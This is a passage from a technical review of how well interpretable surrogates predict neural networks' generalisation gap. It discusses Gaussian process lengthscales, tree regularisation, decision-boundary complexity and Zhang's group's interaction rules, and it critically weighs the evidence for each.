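To fit a kernel, the software searches for the lengthscales that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the Gaussian process gives to the observed values:

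log p(y | X) = −½·yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½·log|K + σ²I| − (n/2)·log 2π

Here y is the list of n observed values, K contains the kernel's value for every pair of inputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term is higher for kernels whose correlations fit the observed values. The second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost any values, so short lengthscales score highest only if the values change quickly.

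When the Gaussian process is a surrogate, y holds the networks' predictions instead of the true answers. Li and colleagues trained groups of networks that shared an architecture and training settings but started from different random weights, then fitted the kernel to each group as a whole. The fitted kernel describes how such networks tend to behave, and any one network may differ.

They first checked that fitted kernels reproduce known behaviour. Earlier research had found that ReLU networks learn slow variations in a function before fast ones. When Li and colleagues trained six-layer networks on sums of sine waves, the kernels fitted early in training contained only low frequencies, and the later ones contained both low and high frequencies. They also fitted kernels to untrained networks of increasing depth. At 256 layers for ReLU networks, and 512 for networks with sine activations, the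 correlation fell sharply towards zero even for nearby inputs. Plots of the networks' outputs showed the same erratic variation, so in these cases the kernels did describe the networks. (Both checks used a different kernel that can represent periodic functions.)

### Comparing the networks' kernel with the data's

To predict the generalisation gap, Li and colleagues split each dataset into 72% for training, 8% for validation and 20% for testing. They fitted one kernel, the data kernel, to the training inputs and their true labels. They fitted another, the surrogate kernel, to the trained networks' predictions on the validation inputs. They then calculated the correlation between the two kernels' lengthscales across features. This calculation needs no labels for the validation inputs, so it counts as a prediction by the standard set out earlier.

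For example, suppose a dataset has three features and the data kernel's lengthscales are 0.5, 2 and 8, so the answers depend strongly on the first feature and hardly at all on the third. If one group of networks has lengthscales of 0.6, 1.8 and 7, their correlation with the data's lengthscales is 1.00. If another group has lengthscales of 7, 2 and 0.6, the correlation is −0.80, because those networks respond strongly to the third feature and almost ignore the first. The method predicts a larger generalisation gap for the second group.

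Li and colleagues illustrate this with a real dataset on which the gap was large. For two of its features, the data kernel's lengthscales were shorter than the feature's range, but the surrogate kernel's were longer. So the networks' predictions on new inputs barely changed with these features, even though both seemed to matter in the training data.

The correlation between two profiles does not depend on their overall scale. If all of a network's lengthscales were half the data's, the correlation would still be 1, even though the network's output would change twice as fast in every direction. The method could therefore fail to detect a network that overfits equally in all directions.

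### How well the profiles tracked the gap

The first experiment used regression tasks (predicting a number) from the UC Irvine repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. Li and colleagues took at most 2,000 examples from each dataset. They trained groups of 25 networks with two layers of 128 hidden units, using four activation functions and several limits on training length. For each type of network, they compared the match between profiles with the average gap across the datasets.

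A closer match was associated with a smaller gap for every type. The Pearson correlations ranged from −0.856 to −0.528, so the match accounted for 28% to 73% of the variation in the gap. Rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the datasets, ranged from −0.868 to −0.716. The correlation remained negative, and moderate to strong, after removing any single dataset.

These figures compare datasets, with the type of network held fixed. They show that the method can help identify datasets on which a given type of network will generalise badly, but not that it can help choose between networks for one dataset. Part of the correlation might come from dataset size. A sample of 2,000 examples has only 160 validation inputs, and a dataset of 500 has 40. Both kernels are hard to estimate on a small dataset, so their profiles may match poorly, and networks also tend to have larger generalisation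 gaps on small datasets.

The second experiment is closer to choosing a network. Li and colleagues combined four activation functions, two depths, two widths and two learning rates into 32 training configurations. They trained 50 networks for each configuration and compared configurations within each dataset. They kept only datasets on which the match between profiles varied by more than 0.025 across configurations, because with less variation the configurations would be almost indistinguishable by this measure.

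On five of the seven remaining datasets, configurations with a closer match had smaller gaps, as expected. On the other two, pendulum and protein, they had larger gaps. If the direction on each dataset were a coin toss, five or more of the seven would come out as expected 23% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence.

On the pendulum dataset, networks with tanh activations (a smooth S-shaped function) produced the reversal. Li and colleagues suggest that the Matérn kernel describes such networks poorly, and the correlations in the first experiment were also weaker for tanh networks. For the protein dataset, they cite earlier work in which a Gaussian process fitted to the whole dataset still had a high test error. Both explanations are plausible, and they imply that the lengthscales mean little when the Gaussian process describes the networks or the data badly. But Li and colleagues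 proposed them after seeing the results. Someone using the method on a new problem would need a rule, fixed in advance, for when the fit is too poor to trust.

The second experiment also stopped every network after 500 training steps. Configurations with a low learning rate may have fitted the training data less closely by then. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by training every network to the same loss. Without a similar control, it is hard to tell how much the lengthscales help predict the generalisation gap beyond what can be predicted from the training error and the settings.

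Li and colleagues tested another property of the surrogate, the marginal likelihood of the training data under the kernel fitted to the networks. This likelihood is high when the true answers resemble the functions the networks tend to produce. Higher values went with lower test error on five of the seven datasets. The result was sensitive to the noise variance in the kernel calculation, which they set to 0.5, half the variance of the standardised answers.

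The same quantity can also help predict, before training, which type of network will generalise better. In small experiments, Li and colleagues fitted kernels to untrained networks of two types and compared their test errors after training. The type with the higher marginal likelihood had the lower test error each time, including with one or three hidden layers and with different training methods. These tests used simple artificial functions and compared only ReLU networks with networks that use sine activations, which behave very differently to begin with.

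All the evidence comes from regression with ordinary feedforward networks. The calculation inverts the matrix K, so computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Approximations exist, but Li and colleagues left them to future work. The method also requires many trained networks, 1,600 for a single dataset (50 for each of 32 configurations).

### Leaving out one example at a time

Once the software has inverted K, a Gaussian process can predict each training example from all the others at almost no extra cost. The prediction for example i is

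μ_i = y_i − [K⁻¹y]_i/[K⁻¹]_ii

Li and colleagues used a Gaussian process surrogate to find influential examples, those whose removal would change a network's predictions most. They compared the surrogate's estimates with the results of retraining ten networks without each example, on an artificial function of one variable. The examples that the surrogate predicted poorly tended to be the ones whose removal changed the networks most. The surrogate overestimated the influence of examples at the edge of the data. The experiment did not estimate the generalisation gap.

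*DeepNNK* (Shekkizhar and Ortega, 2020) uses the leave-one-out idea to estimate how well a classifier generalises. It replaces the network's final layer with an interpolation between training examples. For a new input, it selects training examples with nearby features in the last hidden layer, gives them non-negative weights and combines their labels. A person can inspect the selected examples to see what the prediction is based on. To estimate the error, the method predicts each training example from its neighbours, without using its own label. This requires neither test data nor retraining.

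Unlike ordinary leave-one-out testing, the estimate relies on features that the network learned from all the training labels, including the one the interpolation leaves out. If a network had memorised its labels and placed training images with the same label close together, the interpolation would make few errors on those images even if the labels were random. Retraining without each example would avoid this problem, but it would remove the saving in computation.

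### Building tree size into training

For decision trees, the most relevant experiments deliberately vary the size of the tree. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained networks so that a small tree could approximate them. They measured size by average path length, the mean number of tests a tree applies before giving a prediction. If 90% of inputs reach a leaf after two tests and the other 10% need twelve, the average path length is 3. The tree could have many more nodes than this, but most of them would affect few inputs.

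Their method, called tree regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ·Ω(W)

where W is the list of the network's weights, Ω(W) is the average path length of a tree fitted to the network's yes-or-no outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating Ω(W) is straightforward. The software runs the network on training inputs, fits a tree to the outputs, prunes branches that do not help, and counts the tests on each input's path.

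Gradient descent cannot use this number directly, because it relies on how a tiny change in each weight affects the loss. A tiny change usually leaves every yes-or-no output the same, so the tree stays the same too. Occasionally it changes an output, and the path length jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

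The estimator learns from examples of weights with known path lengths. Wu and colleagues collected these examples during training and added others from random weights and from networks trained without the penalty. They retrained the estimator regularly on recent examples because the weights kept changing. In their tests, its estimates closely followed the true path lengths.

### Path length and accuracy on medical and speech data

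Wu and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. The networks predicted outcomes for hospital patients with sepsis, predicted the results of HIV treatment, and detected stop consonants such as "b" and "g" in recorded speech. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

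The table shows results on held-out data for selected penalty strengths. The ordinary trees were trained on the true labels, without a network. For sepsis and HIV, one network predicts several outcomes together. The path length is the total over those outcomes, while the AUC is for the named outcome only.

| Task | Model | Path length | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | No penalty | 69.0 | 0.962 |
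| | λ = 10 | 46.7 | 0.929 |
| | λ = 500 | 28.4 | 0.900 |
| | λ = 1,000 | 17.2 | 0.708 |
| | Ordinary tree | 59.2 | 0.867 |
| Sepsis: ventilation | No penalty | 94.2 | 0.878 |
| | λ = 70 | 61.0 | 0.881 |
| | λ = 2,000 | 48.2 | 0.834 |
| | λ = 7,000 | 20.2 | 0.657 |
| | Ordinary tree | 76.2 | 0.851 |
| HIV: mortality | No penalty | 67.2 | 0.822 |
| | λ = 300 | 54.1 | 0.818 |
| | λ = 5,000 | 23.9 | 0.758 |
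| | λ = 8,000 | 7.4 | 0.741 |
| | Ordinary tree | 62.2 | 0.760 |

This worked fairly well as a way of making networks easier to follow. On the speech task, a penalised network with a path length of 28.4 had a higher AUC than an ordinary tree with more than twice the path length. The fitted trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. A sepsis specialist thought the tree for ventilation relied on sensible measurements, all related to breathing. He found the tree for deaths in hospital harder to accept, because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it. His doubts led to hypotheses about important variables that the data did not record.

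The results are less encouraging as evidence about generalisation. Shortening the paths generally lowered performance on held-out data, slowly at first and then sharply. The main exception in the table is the sepsis network with λ = 70, which did better than the unpenalised network on all five sepsis outcomes, by 0.001 to 0.010. The sepsis network with λ = 20 did worse than the unpenalised network on all five, so the improvement may be noise.

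Wu and colleagues changed the path length themselves, which gives their experiment an advantage over a correlation. But the penalty changes the whole network at once, so when performance falls, the cause might be the shorter paths or the difficulty of fitting the data under a strong penalty. Networks with similar path lengths can also perform differently. On one HIV outcome, at path lengths between 10 and 15, networks trained with the tree penalty had AUCs 0.03 to 0.15 higher than networks trained with standard penalties on the size of the weights.

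These scores also can't show whether the generalisation gap shrank, because they cover only held-out data. A very strong penalty probably does shrink the gap, by pushing the network towards giving every input the same answer. Such a network needs a tree with no tests, and it performs about equally badly on training and held-out data. A network with a short path could therefore have a small gap but a high error.

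### Does path length rank ordinary networks?

Wu and colleagues also report path lengths for networks trained without any penalty. They report them for other reasons, but the figures allow a small check of whether path length tracks performance when training isn't designed to shorten it. The sepsis AUCs are for predicting death in hospital.

| Hidden units | Speech path length | Speech AUC | Sepsis path length | Sepsis AUC |
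|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.3 | 0.945 | 45.4 | 0.736 |
| 10 | 60.1 | 0.951 | 58.1 | 0.749 |
| 25 | 62.1 | 0.955 | 62.0 | 0.758 |
| 50 | 65.0 | 0.958 | 76.5 | 0.743 |
| 75 | 69.0 | 0.962 | 87.4 | 0.741 |

On the speech task, networks with longer paths performed better throughout. On sepsis, this held only up to 25 hidden units, after which performance declined while the paths kept getting longer. Ranking the networks by number of hidden units gives exactly the same order as ranking them by path length, so fitting the trees adds nothing to the ranking here. The generalisation gap may still have widened with path length on both tasks, since larger networks usually fit their training data more closely.

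Path length may also be too unstable to rank similar networks. On an artificial task, ten networks were trained with a strong penalty from different random starting weights. Seven produced trees with the same structure, and the other three produced similar trees. Under a very weak penalty, the size and shape of the trees varied widely. Ordinary networks resemble the weakly penalised ones. If ten such networks are about equally accurate, differences in their path lengths are mostly noise.

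The tree also depends on how it is fitted. Wu and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples in each leaf for the medical tasks and 5,000 for speech, and they report that tuning such settings was important for getting useful trees. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard software can also fit different trees to the same network, because it examines features in a random order. Fixing the random seed reduced the estimator's mean squared error in predicting path length from 0.116 to 0.024.

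Neither paper on tree regularisation directly tests whether the size of an extracted tree predicts the measured gap.

### When a shorter path helps

The 2019 paper by Wu and colleagues has better evidence, from tasks on which networks overfit, that simplicity can improve generalisation. It divides the inputs into regions, such as patients in different hospital units, and fits a separate tree in each. The penalty applies mainly to the regions with the longest average paths. Penalising the total path length over all regions worked less well, because training could reduce the total by predicting the same label everywhere in a region.

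In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained networks to classify points by whether they lay inside one of five rectangles placed side by side, two of them slightly higher than the others. They used only 250 training points and flipped 5% of the labels to encourage overfitting, then tested the networks on many more points with correct labels.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Path length |
|---|---|---|
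| No penalty | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| A tree per region, total penalised | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| A tree per region, longest paths penalised | 93.1% | 8.2 |

All four penalties shortened the paths and raised accuracy, but the network with the shortest paths ranked fourth of five in accuracy. The network with shorter paths was more accurate in seven of the ten pairs, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.4. Wu and colleagues also supplied the boundaries between regions when training the two best networks, which probably explains much of those networks' advantage.

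Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on four public datasets, covering bank marketing, particle physics, incomes and wine quality. They deliberately trained six-layer networks past the point where overfitting began, so the unpenalised networks did poorly on test data. The networks with a penalty for each region did best on all four datasets. Strengthening the single-tree penalty, or a penalty on squared weights, soon made the networks predict only one label.

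Simplifying a network seems to help when the network has overfitted and the simplification suits the task. Tree size would then be one of several penalties worth trying during training. But because the best path length differs from task to task, there is no set length above which a reader of a finished tree should expect a large generalisation gap.

### The shape of the decision boundary

A tree describes a classifier's decision boundary by dividing the input space into regions. Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the boundary without fitting a tree. They hypothesised that, among networks with nearly perfect training accuracy on the same data, those with simpler boundaries generalise better.

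The method locates the network's decision boundary by drawing a straight line between two training examples from different classes. The network's prediction has to change somewhere on this line, so the method takes small steps along it to find the point where the scores for the two classes are closest to equal. If the examples are images of a cat and a dog, this point looks like a blend of the two. Repeating this between one example and several neighbouring examples from the other class gives a cluster of points on one part of the boundary.

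The method then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points are most spread out. If p_i is the share of the total spread that lies in direction i, and there are n directions, the score is

complexity = −Σ p_i·log p_i / log n

For points that can spread in two directions, the score is 1 if they spread equally in both and 0.08 if 99% of the spread is in one. Guan and Loew calculate thousands of these local scores for each network, using only the network and its training data, and compare the networks' averages.

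| Task | Network | Mean score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Three hidden layers of 20 units, with dropout | 0.087 | 97.0% |
| | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 0.113 | 92.1% |
| Cats and dogs | Three convolutional layers | 0.850 | 73.0% |
| | One convolutional layer | 0.877 | 62.6% |
| | No convolutional layers | 0.887 | 58.3% |

The score ordered the networks correctly on both tasks. For the photographs, the order was the same for every number of neighbours tried, from 3 to 30. The reported p-values are extremely small, but they only show that one network's local scores differ from another's. The evidence that the score predicts generalisation comes from five networks, and an unrelated score would order them correctly on both tasks one time in twelve.

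The networks also differ in ways that would predict the result without a surrogate. The worse breast cancer network has about 22 times as many parameters as the better one and no dropout. On the photographs, all three networks had training accuracies above 95%, so their gaps were at least 22, 32 and 37 percentage points. Distinguishing between networks this different is much easier than choosing among several good ones.

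It is also doubtful that the score measures complexity. With 30 features, the simplest boundary is flat but still extends in 29 directions. If the points sampled from it were spread equally over all 29, the score would be log 29/log 30 = 0.99, almost the maximum. Guan and Loew acknowledge the opposite problem, that points sampled from a bumpy boundary can happen to lie along a line and get a low score. They also say that a single network's score is meaningless on its own and that scores cannot be compared across datasets.

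### Predictors that offer no readable model

Other predictors are not designed to be interpretable. One is the input margin, the distance from an example to the nearest point on the decision boundary. It measures how much the example must change before the network's answer changes. Larger margins suggest that small differences between training and test examples will rarely change the answer. Guan and Loew's line search gives an upper limit on the margin, because the point it finds is on the boundary but may not be the nearest one.

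*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2019) extends the idea to the hidden layers. It summarises the margins of the training examples at several layers and fits a linear formula that predicts the gap from these summaries. The formula must be fitted on networks whose gaps are already known before it can be applied to others. It predicts the gap in percentage points, whereas a lengthscale correlation or an average path length only gives a ranking. A similar formula could be fitted to lengthscale profiles, but it would need many more datasets than Li and colleagues used.

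Topological predictors summarise how a network's units work together. *Computing the Testing Error Without a Testing Set* (Corneanu and colleagues, 2020) treats two units as close if their activity is strongly correlated across inputs. It links units closer than some threshold, raises the threshold step by step, and records when loops and cavities appear in the structure and when they fill in. A linear formula then converts a summary of these records into an estimate of the gap. The summary is compact, but a loop among hidden units has no obvious meaning in terms of the task.

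Unlike a margin or a count of loops, a lengthscale profile can suggest why a gap is large, for example because the networks ignore a feature that matters. Researchers would need to run both types of predictor on the same networks to find out whether the more readable type predicts the gap less well. The existing results can't be compared, because the winning entry in the 2020 competition had to work on image networks its designers had never seen, whereas Li and colleagues tested their method only on small regression tasks they chose themselves.

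## Do the logical rules extracted from a network reveal overfitting?

Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University writes a network's score for one input as a sum of logical rules. One rule might add 2 to the score for "dog" when the image patches showing a nose, a tongue and a cheek are all visible. The group argues that these rules reveal overfitting, because an overfitted network relies more on rules that combine many parts of the input.

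### Extracting the rules

The researcher divides an input into n variables, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. To mask a variable, the researcher replaces it with a fixed baseline value, often its average over the dataset. Each variable can be visible or masked, so the input has 2^n versions, and the network gives each version a score. The score is usually log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's probability for the true label.

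An AND interaction is the part of the score that appears only when every variable in a set S is visible. Its formula comes from game theory:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is the score when only the variables in T are visible, and |S| is the number of variables in S, called the order of the interaction. Suppose an input has two variables, and the score is 0 with both masked, 1 with only one visible and 5 with both visible. Each variable has an effect of 1 by itself, and the interaction between them is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. The three effects add up to the full score of 5.

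An OR interaction appears when at least one variable in the set is visible. In a film review, for example, either "disappointing" or "uninspiring" might be enough to push the score towards "negative". If the score is 1 whenever one or both words are visible, a single OR interaction with an effect of 1 describes it, whereas it would take three AND interactions, with effects of 1 for each word and −1 for the pair.

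The group's early work on overfitting used only AND interactions. Later papers divide each score into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the division that minimises the total absolute size of the interactions. Sometimes more than one division achieves this minimum. In the first example, an OR interaction of 1 and an AND interaction of 4 reproduce the same four scores, and their total size is also 5. Single variables contributed 2 of the 5 units in the original description but contribute nothing in this one. The same exchange is possible whenever two variables have positive effects separately and a further positive effect together, so the measured amount of high-order interaction in a network can depend on which of several equally good solutions the software finds.

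### What the matching theorem covers

The group's central theorem is that the rules match the network exactly on every masked version of the input. The network's score for any version equals its score with everything masked plus the interactions that the visible variables trigger. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present this in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* as one of the guarantees that the rules are faithful to the network.

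The match is guaranteed because the formula only rearranges the scores. With ten variables there are 1,024 scores, and the AND interactions, together with the fully masked score, are 1,024 numbers calculated from them. The formula would match an untrained network or a list of random scores just as exactly, so the match gives no information about what the network has learned. The 1,024 rules are also no easier to read than the scores.

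The explanation is useful only if a few rules do most of the work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, found that 80–95% of the interactions in their networks had almost no effect. For an input with ten variables, that would leave between about 50 and 200 rules. The group has also proved that the number of large interactions grows much more slowly than 2^n, provided that the network meets three conditions:

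- It has no interactions above some maximum order.
- Its average score rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- Its average score does not fall too steeply as more of the input is hidden.

Ren and colleagues justify the first condition by arguing that extremely high-order interactions usually represent overfitted patterns, which networks are unlikely to learn in practice. The theorem is therefore least certain to hold for the networks that have overfitted most. The match with the network also becomes approximate once the researcher discards the small interactions.

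Even the exact version covers only masked copies of one input, so the rules are a local surrogate. A new photograph has its own interactions, which can be found only by running the network on masked copies of it. The group replies that the same large interactions often recur in different inputs of the same class and usually push the score in the same direction. If so, the rules do describe something general about the network, but this is an experimental finding that does not follow from the theorem and may not hold for a new network or dataset.

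### The choice of mask

The rules also depend on the baseline value. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, and the input is 2 and 3. If masking sets a number to 0, the score is 6 when both numbers are visible and 0 otherwise, so the only effect is an interaction of order two, with size 6. If masking sets a number to 1, the four scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The separate effects are then 1 and 2, and the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. Changing only the baseline value moves more than half of the effect from order two to order one.

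The mask varies with the type of data. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a special "mask" token for text and average values for clusters of points in three-dimensional shapes. For most image datasets, they divided the output of an early layer into an 8 × 8 grid, chose ten patches at random from the central 36, and masked patches by setting them to zero. The rules describe interactions among those ten patches only. The order of an interaction also depends on the grid, because an object that fills two patches would fill eight if the patches were half as wide.

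Ren and colleagues note that their group has developed a way to learn suitable baseline values, originally for a related method of measuring each variable's importance. A learned baseline may be less arbitrary than zero or an average. But to support a claim about overfitting, the researcher would still have to show that it holds with other reasonable baselines.

### Comparing training inputs with test inputs

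Zhou and colleagues tested the link with overfitting in several ways. They trained seven-layer MLPs on census records and on data about television news, and three types of image network (AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11) on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They checked whether the interactions found on training inputs also appeared on test inputs.

For each class, they averaged the effect of every interaction over the training inputs, did the same for the test inputs, and compared the two lists with the Jaccard similarity:

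similarity = (sum of the smaller value in each pair) / (sum of the larger value in each pair)

Suppose three interactions have average effects of 4, 2 and 0 on training inputs and 3, 2 and 1 on test inputs. The similarity is (3 + 2 + 0)/(4 + 2 + 1) = 0.71. (The real calculation lists positive and negative effects separately.) On the census, television and MNIST data, low-order interactions usually had higher similarity than high-order ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same decline with order in a 2024 study that added bird photographs and Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small photographs of many kinds of object.

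Overfitting through high-order interactions would produce this pattern, but noise would produce a similar one. An interaction of order m adds and subtracts 2^m scores. Ren and colleagues prove that if each score contains independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the interaction has variance 2^m·σ². Its standard deviation is therefore about 1.4σ for one variable and 16σ for eight. High-order averages would then differ more between any two samples of inputs, even if the network had seen neither. Calculating the similarity between two random halves of the test set would be a useful control. If that similarity fell just as steeply with order, the decline would not be evidence of overfitting.

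For images, the comparison identifies an interaction by the positions of its patches. This makes sense for MNIST, where the digits are centred and similar in size, but in ordinary photographs the same patch might show a wing in one image and sky in another. The more patches an interaction involves, the less likely they are to show the same things in different photographs, even if the network generalises well.

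Zhou and colleagues also found that high-order interactions are less stable. When they altered inputs slightly to mislead the network, a larger share of high-order than low-order interactions changed sign. They argue on theoretical grounds that when random noise is added to the input, the variance of an interaction should grow roughly exponentially with its order, and their measurements agreed.

### Networks trained to overfit

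In the most direct test, Zhou and colleagues trained the three types of image network with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels wrong, to induce overfitting. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising it, since nothing in the image supports that label. Networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions and learned their low-order ones more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference within single networks. They mislabelled 0.17% of the training images, then compared the interactions for 100 of these images with those for 100 correctly labelled ones. The networks used interactions of much higher order for the mislabelled images. The architecture and training settings were the same for both groups, so they can't explain the difference.

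These experiments give reasonable evidence that memorising wrong labels produces high-order interactions. They are less informative about ordinary overfitting, where all the labels are right and networks differ in depth, learning rate or batch size. Zhou and colleagues used the share of wrong labels to measure how overfitted a network was. Dziugaite and colleagues found that a measure can predict generalisation correctly when one training setting changes but fail when another does.

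High-order interactions can also be correct. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the network had to output 1 only when every variable in a chosen set was visible. When the set was large, the correct solution was a single high-order interaction. The network first learned a mixture of incorrect low-order interactions and removed them later. Someone who treated high order as a sign of overfitting would therefore have preferred the earlier, incorrect version of the network.

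### How interactions change during training

Zhang and colleagues followed interactions through training in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes, and describe two phases. An untrained network has mostly medium-order interactions. In the first phase, training removes these and leaves mainly low-order ones. In the second, the network adds interactions of gradually increasing order. They report that the difference between test loss and training loss starts to widen at the beginning of the second phase. (Loss is the quantity that training minimises. It depends on the probabilities the network gives, so the gap in loss can widen even while the network gets more test examples right.)

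The timing is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues defined the boundary between the phases as the point where the loss gap began to grow. Their finding that interactions were simplest around that point does not depend on this definition. They also note that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, because the network is still learning useful patterns along with overfitted ones. Stopping training as soon as the order of the interactions began to rise would therefore give a less accurate network.

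Ren and colleagues derived the two phases mathematically by treating training as a regression problem in which noise in the network's parameters gradually disappears. Because the noise in an interaction doubles with each additional variable, high-order interactions stay small until the noise is low. The derived distributions closely matched those of real networks, but Ren and colleagues chose the noise level for each stage of training to give the best match. The calculation also starts from the interactions of the fully trained network, so the theory can explain how a network reached its final state but cannot predict that state.

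### Two shapes of distribution

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, look at the total strength of the interactions at each order. They propose that interactions which generalise have a decay-shaped distribution, strongest at order one and weaker at each higher order, while those that do not have a spindle-shaped distribution, strongest at medium orders.

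The spindle shape comes from counting. Ten variables form 10 sets of one, 45 sets of two, 252 sets of five and a single set of ten. If every interaction is a random number of about the same size, the sets of five have the greatest total strength because there are so many of them. Cheng and colleagues model this part as

spindle strength at order m = β · C(αn, m)

where C(αn, m) is the number of ways to choose m variables from αn, extended to values of αn that are not whole numbers. The factor α allows for variables that do not interact, and β sets the overall size. For the decay-shaped part, they take the interactions of a fully trained network and use Ren and colleagues' formula to shrink them, with the high orders shrinking most. Two more numbers control the amount of shrinkage and the overall size. They then adjust all four numbers until the two parts together match the strengths measured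 in the network.

The fit was good, and the spindle part behaved as expected. It shrank early in training and grew again once the loss gap began to widen. It also grew when Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained networks or made small misleading changes to the inputs, while the decay part changed little.

Random changes to the weights are not the same as overfitting, though, and noise produces a spindle almost by definition. Cheng and colleagues answer that when a network learns a pattern to fit a few difficult examples, that pattern acts like noise on all the others. This is plausible, particularly as they had added wrong labels to some datasets to make the overfitting more pronounced (1% of the labels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5% for the bird photographs). Networks trained on clean data may not overfit in the same way. They also acknowledge that the shapes describe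 only a general trend, so an individual interaction in the decay part may fail to generalise and one in the spindle part may generalise.

### Checking transfer with a second network

Later in 2025 the group (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Report*) proposed checking interactions one by one against a second network trained on the test set. An interaction in the original network counts as generalisable if the second network has the same interaction on the same input, with an effect above a threshold and in the same direction. If 30 of the original network's 40 large interactions on an input pass this test, 75% count as generalisable.

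He and colleagues use this measure to divide training into three phases. In the first, the network loses many interactions that do not transfer and gains a few simple ones that do. The interactions it adds in the second phase are more complex and transfer less well, so test loss keeps falling but begins to level off. In the third phase, most new interactions are complex and few transfer. The loss gap widens, and test loss may rise.

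He and colleagues conclude that the gap arises directly because the network learns interactions that don't generalise. Some connection between the two is guaranteed, because the interactions on any input add up to the network's score. If the network is less accurate on test inputs, the interactions on those inputs must have changed. To establish a cause, a researcher could remove the interactions that fail to transfer and check whether test error falls, much as Snyder and Vishwanath did when they replaced a faulty component.

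The measure helps explain the gap by showing which interactions failed to transfer, but it cannot predict the gap, because the second network learns from the labelled test set.

The second network is also an imperfect standard. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so a network trained on the test set learns from a fifth as much data. It may therefore miss real patterns, and it will overfit to its own training images. Researchers could instead train two networks on separate halves of the training data and count the interactions they share. This would need no test labels, so they could check whether the count predicts the generalisation gap.

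### Could the distribution shapes give a forecast?

Cheng and colleagues' method does not need a second network, and its fitting procedure does not require test labels. In principle, a researcher could calculate the interactions on training inputs alone and use the relative size of the spindle part as a warning of a large generalisation gap.

The published experiments did use the test set. Cheng and colleagues calculated the interactions on 50 test inputs for each network, using a score based on the true label, and used the gap between training and test loss to decide when overfitting began. The decay part also requires the interactions of a fully trained network, so the method apparently can't be applied to a partly trained network until training has finished.

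Even if those problems were solved, the result would describe the strength at each order but would not estimate the gap in percentage points. That description might still rank networks, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this. They followed individual networks through training and compared them before and after adding noise.

The group has also suggested using interactions to judge individual predictions. Zhang and colleagues argue that a confident answer may be unreliable if it depends on high-order interactions, or on large interactions that nearly cancel. For example, effects of +10 and −8 give the same score as a single effect of +2, but the same percentage change in either of the larger effects would alter the score more. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reports that complex interactions that offset each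 other emerge in the overfitting phase. Researchers could use this idea to forecast errors on new inputs, whose true labels are unknown, if they based the score on the label the network predicts. The forecasts would be useful only if they identified errors better than the network's own confidence does.

Ren and colleagues propose monitoring each training example and treating a rise in its high-order interactions as a sign that the network has begun to overfit it. Developers could then remove the example or stop training. The method requires no test data, but it would have to distinguish examples that the network is memorising harmfully from unusual ones that help it handle similar cases later.

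### The group's later claims

Newer papers apply the rules to much larger networks. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) presents rules for language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of rules describes how a model chose "bonds" as the next word of a sentence about government borrowing. Each set still covers only one prompt.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) states that the two-phase account explains overfitting in all deep networks. This goes beyond the group's own results, because Cheng and colleagues found that BERT-Medium, a language model, did not begin with mainly medium-order interactions. They suggest that it had already learned low-order interactions during pretraining on a large body of text. Most current language models are also pretrained, so the account of the first phase may not apply when developers later adapt them to a task.

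The group has become more cautious about faithfulness. Ren and colleagues accept that a surrogate can match a network's outputs without working the same way, but argue that their rules are different because they are few and recur across inputs. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) concedes that the explanation is "not fully equivalent" to the network's true function and that other representations are possible.

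Quanshi Zhang co-authored all five main studies described here, from Zhou and colleagues in 2023 to He and colleagues in 2025. The studies use many of the same networks and datasets, and the later ones reuse definitions and masking methods from the earlier ones. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same results would be from separate groups that chose their own masks, divided the inputs differently and trained their networks on clean labels.

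## Do networks with learnable activation functions generalise better, and can we tell when?

Learnable activation functions can affect both how well a network generalises and what a person can understand about it, whereas rules extracted after training don't affect its generalisation.

### A bound from sizes and slopes

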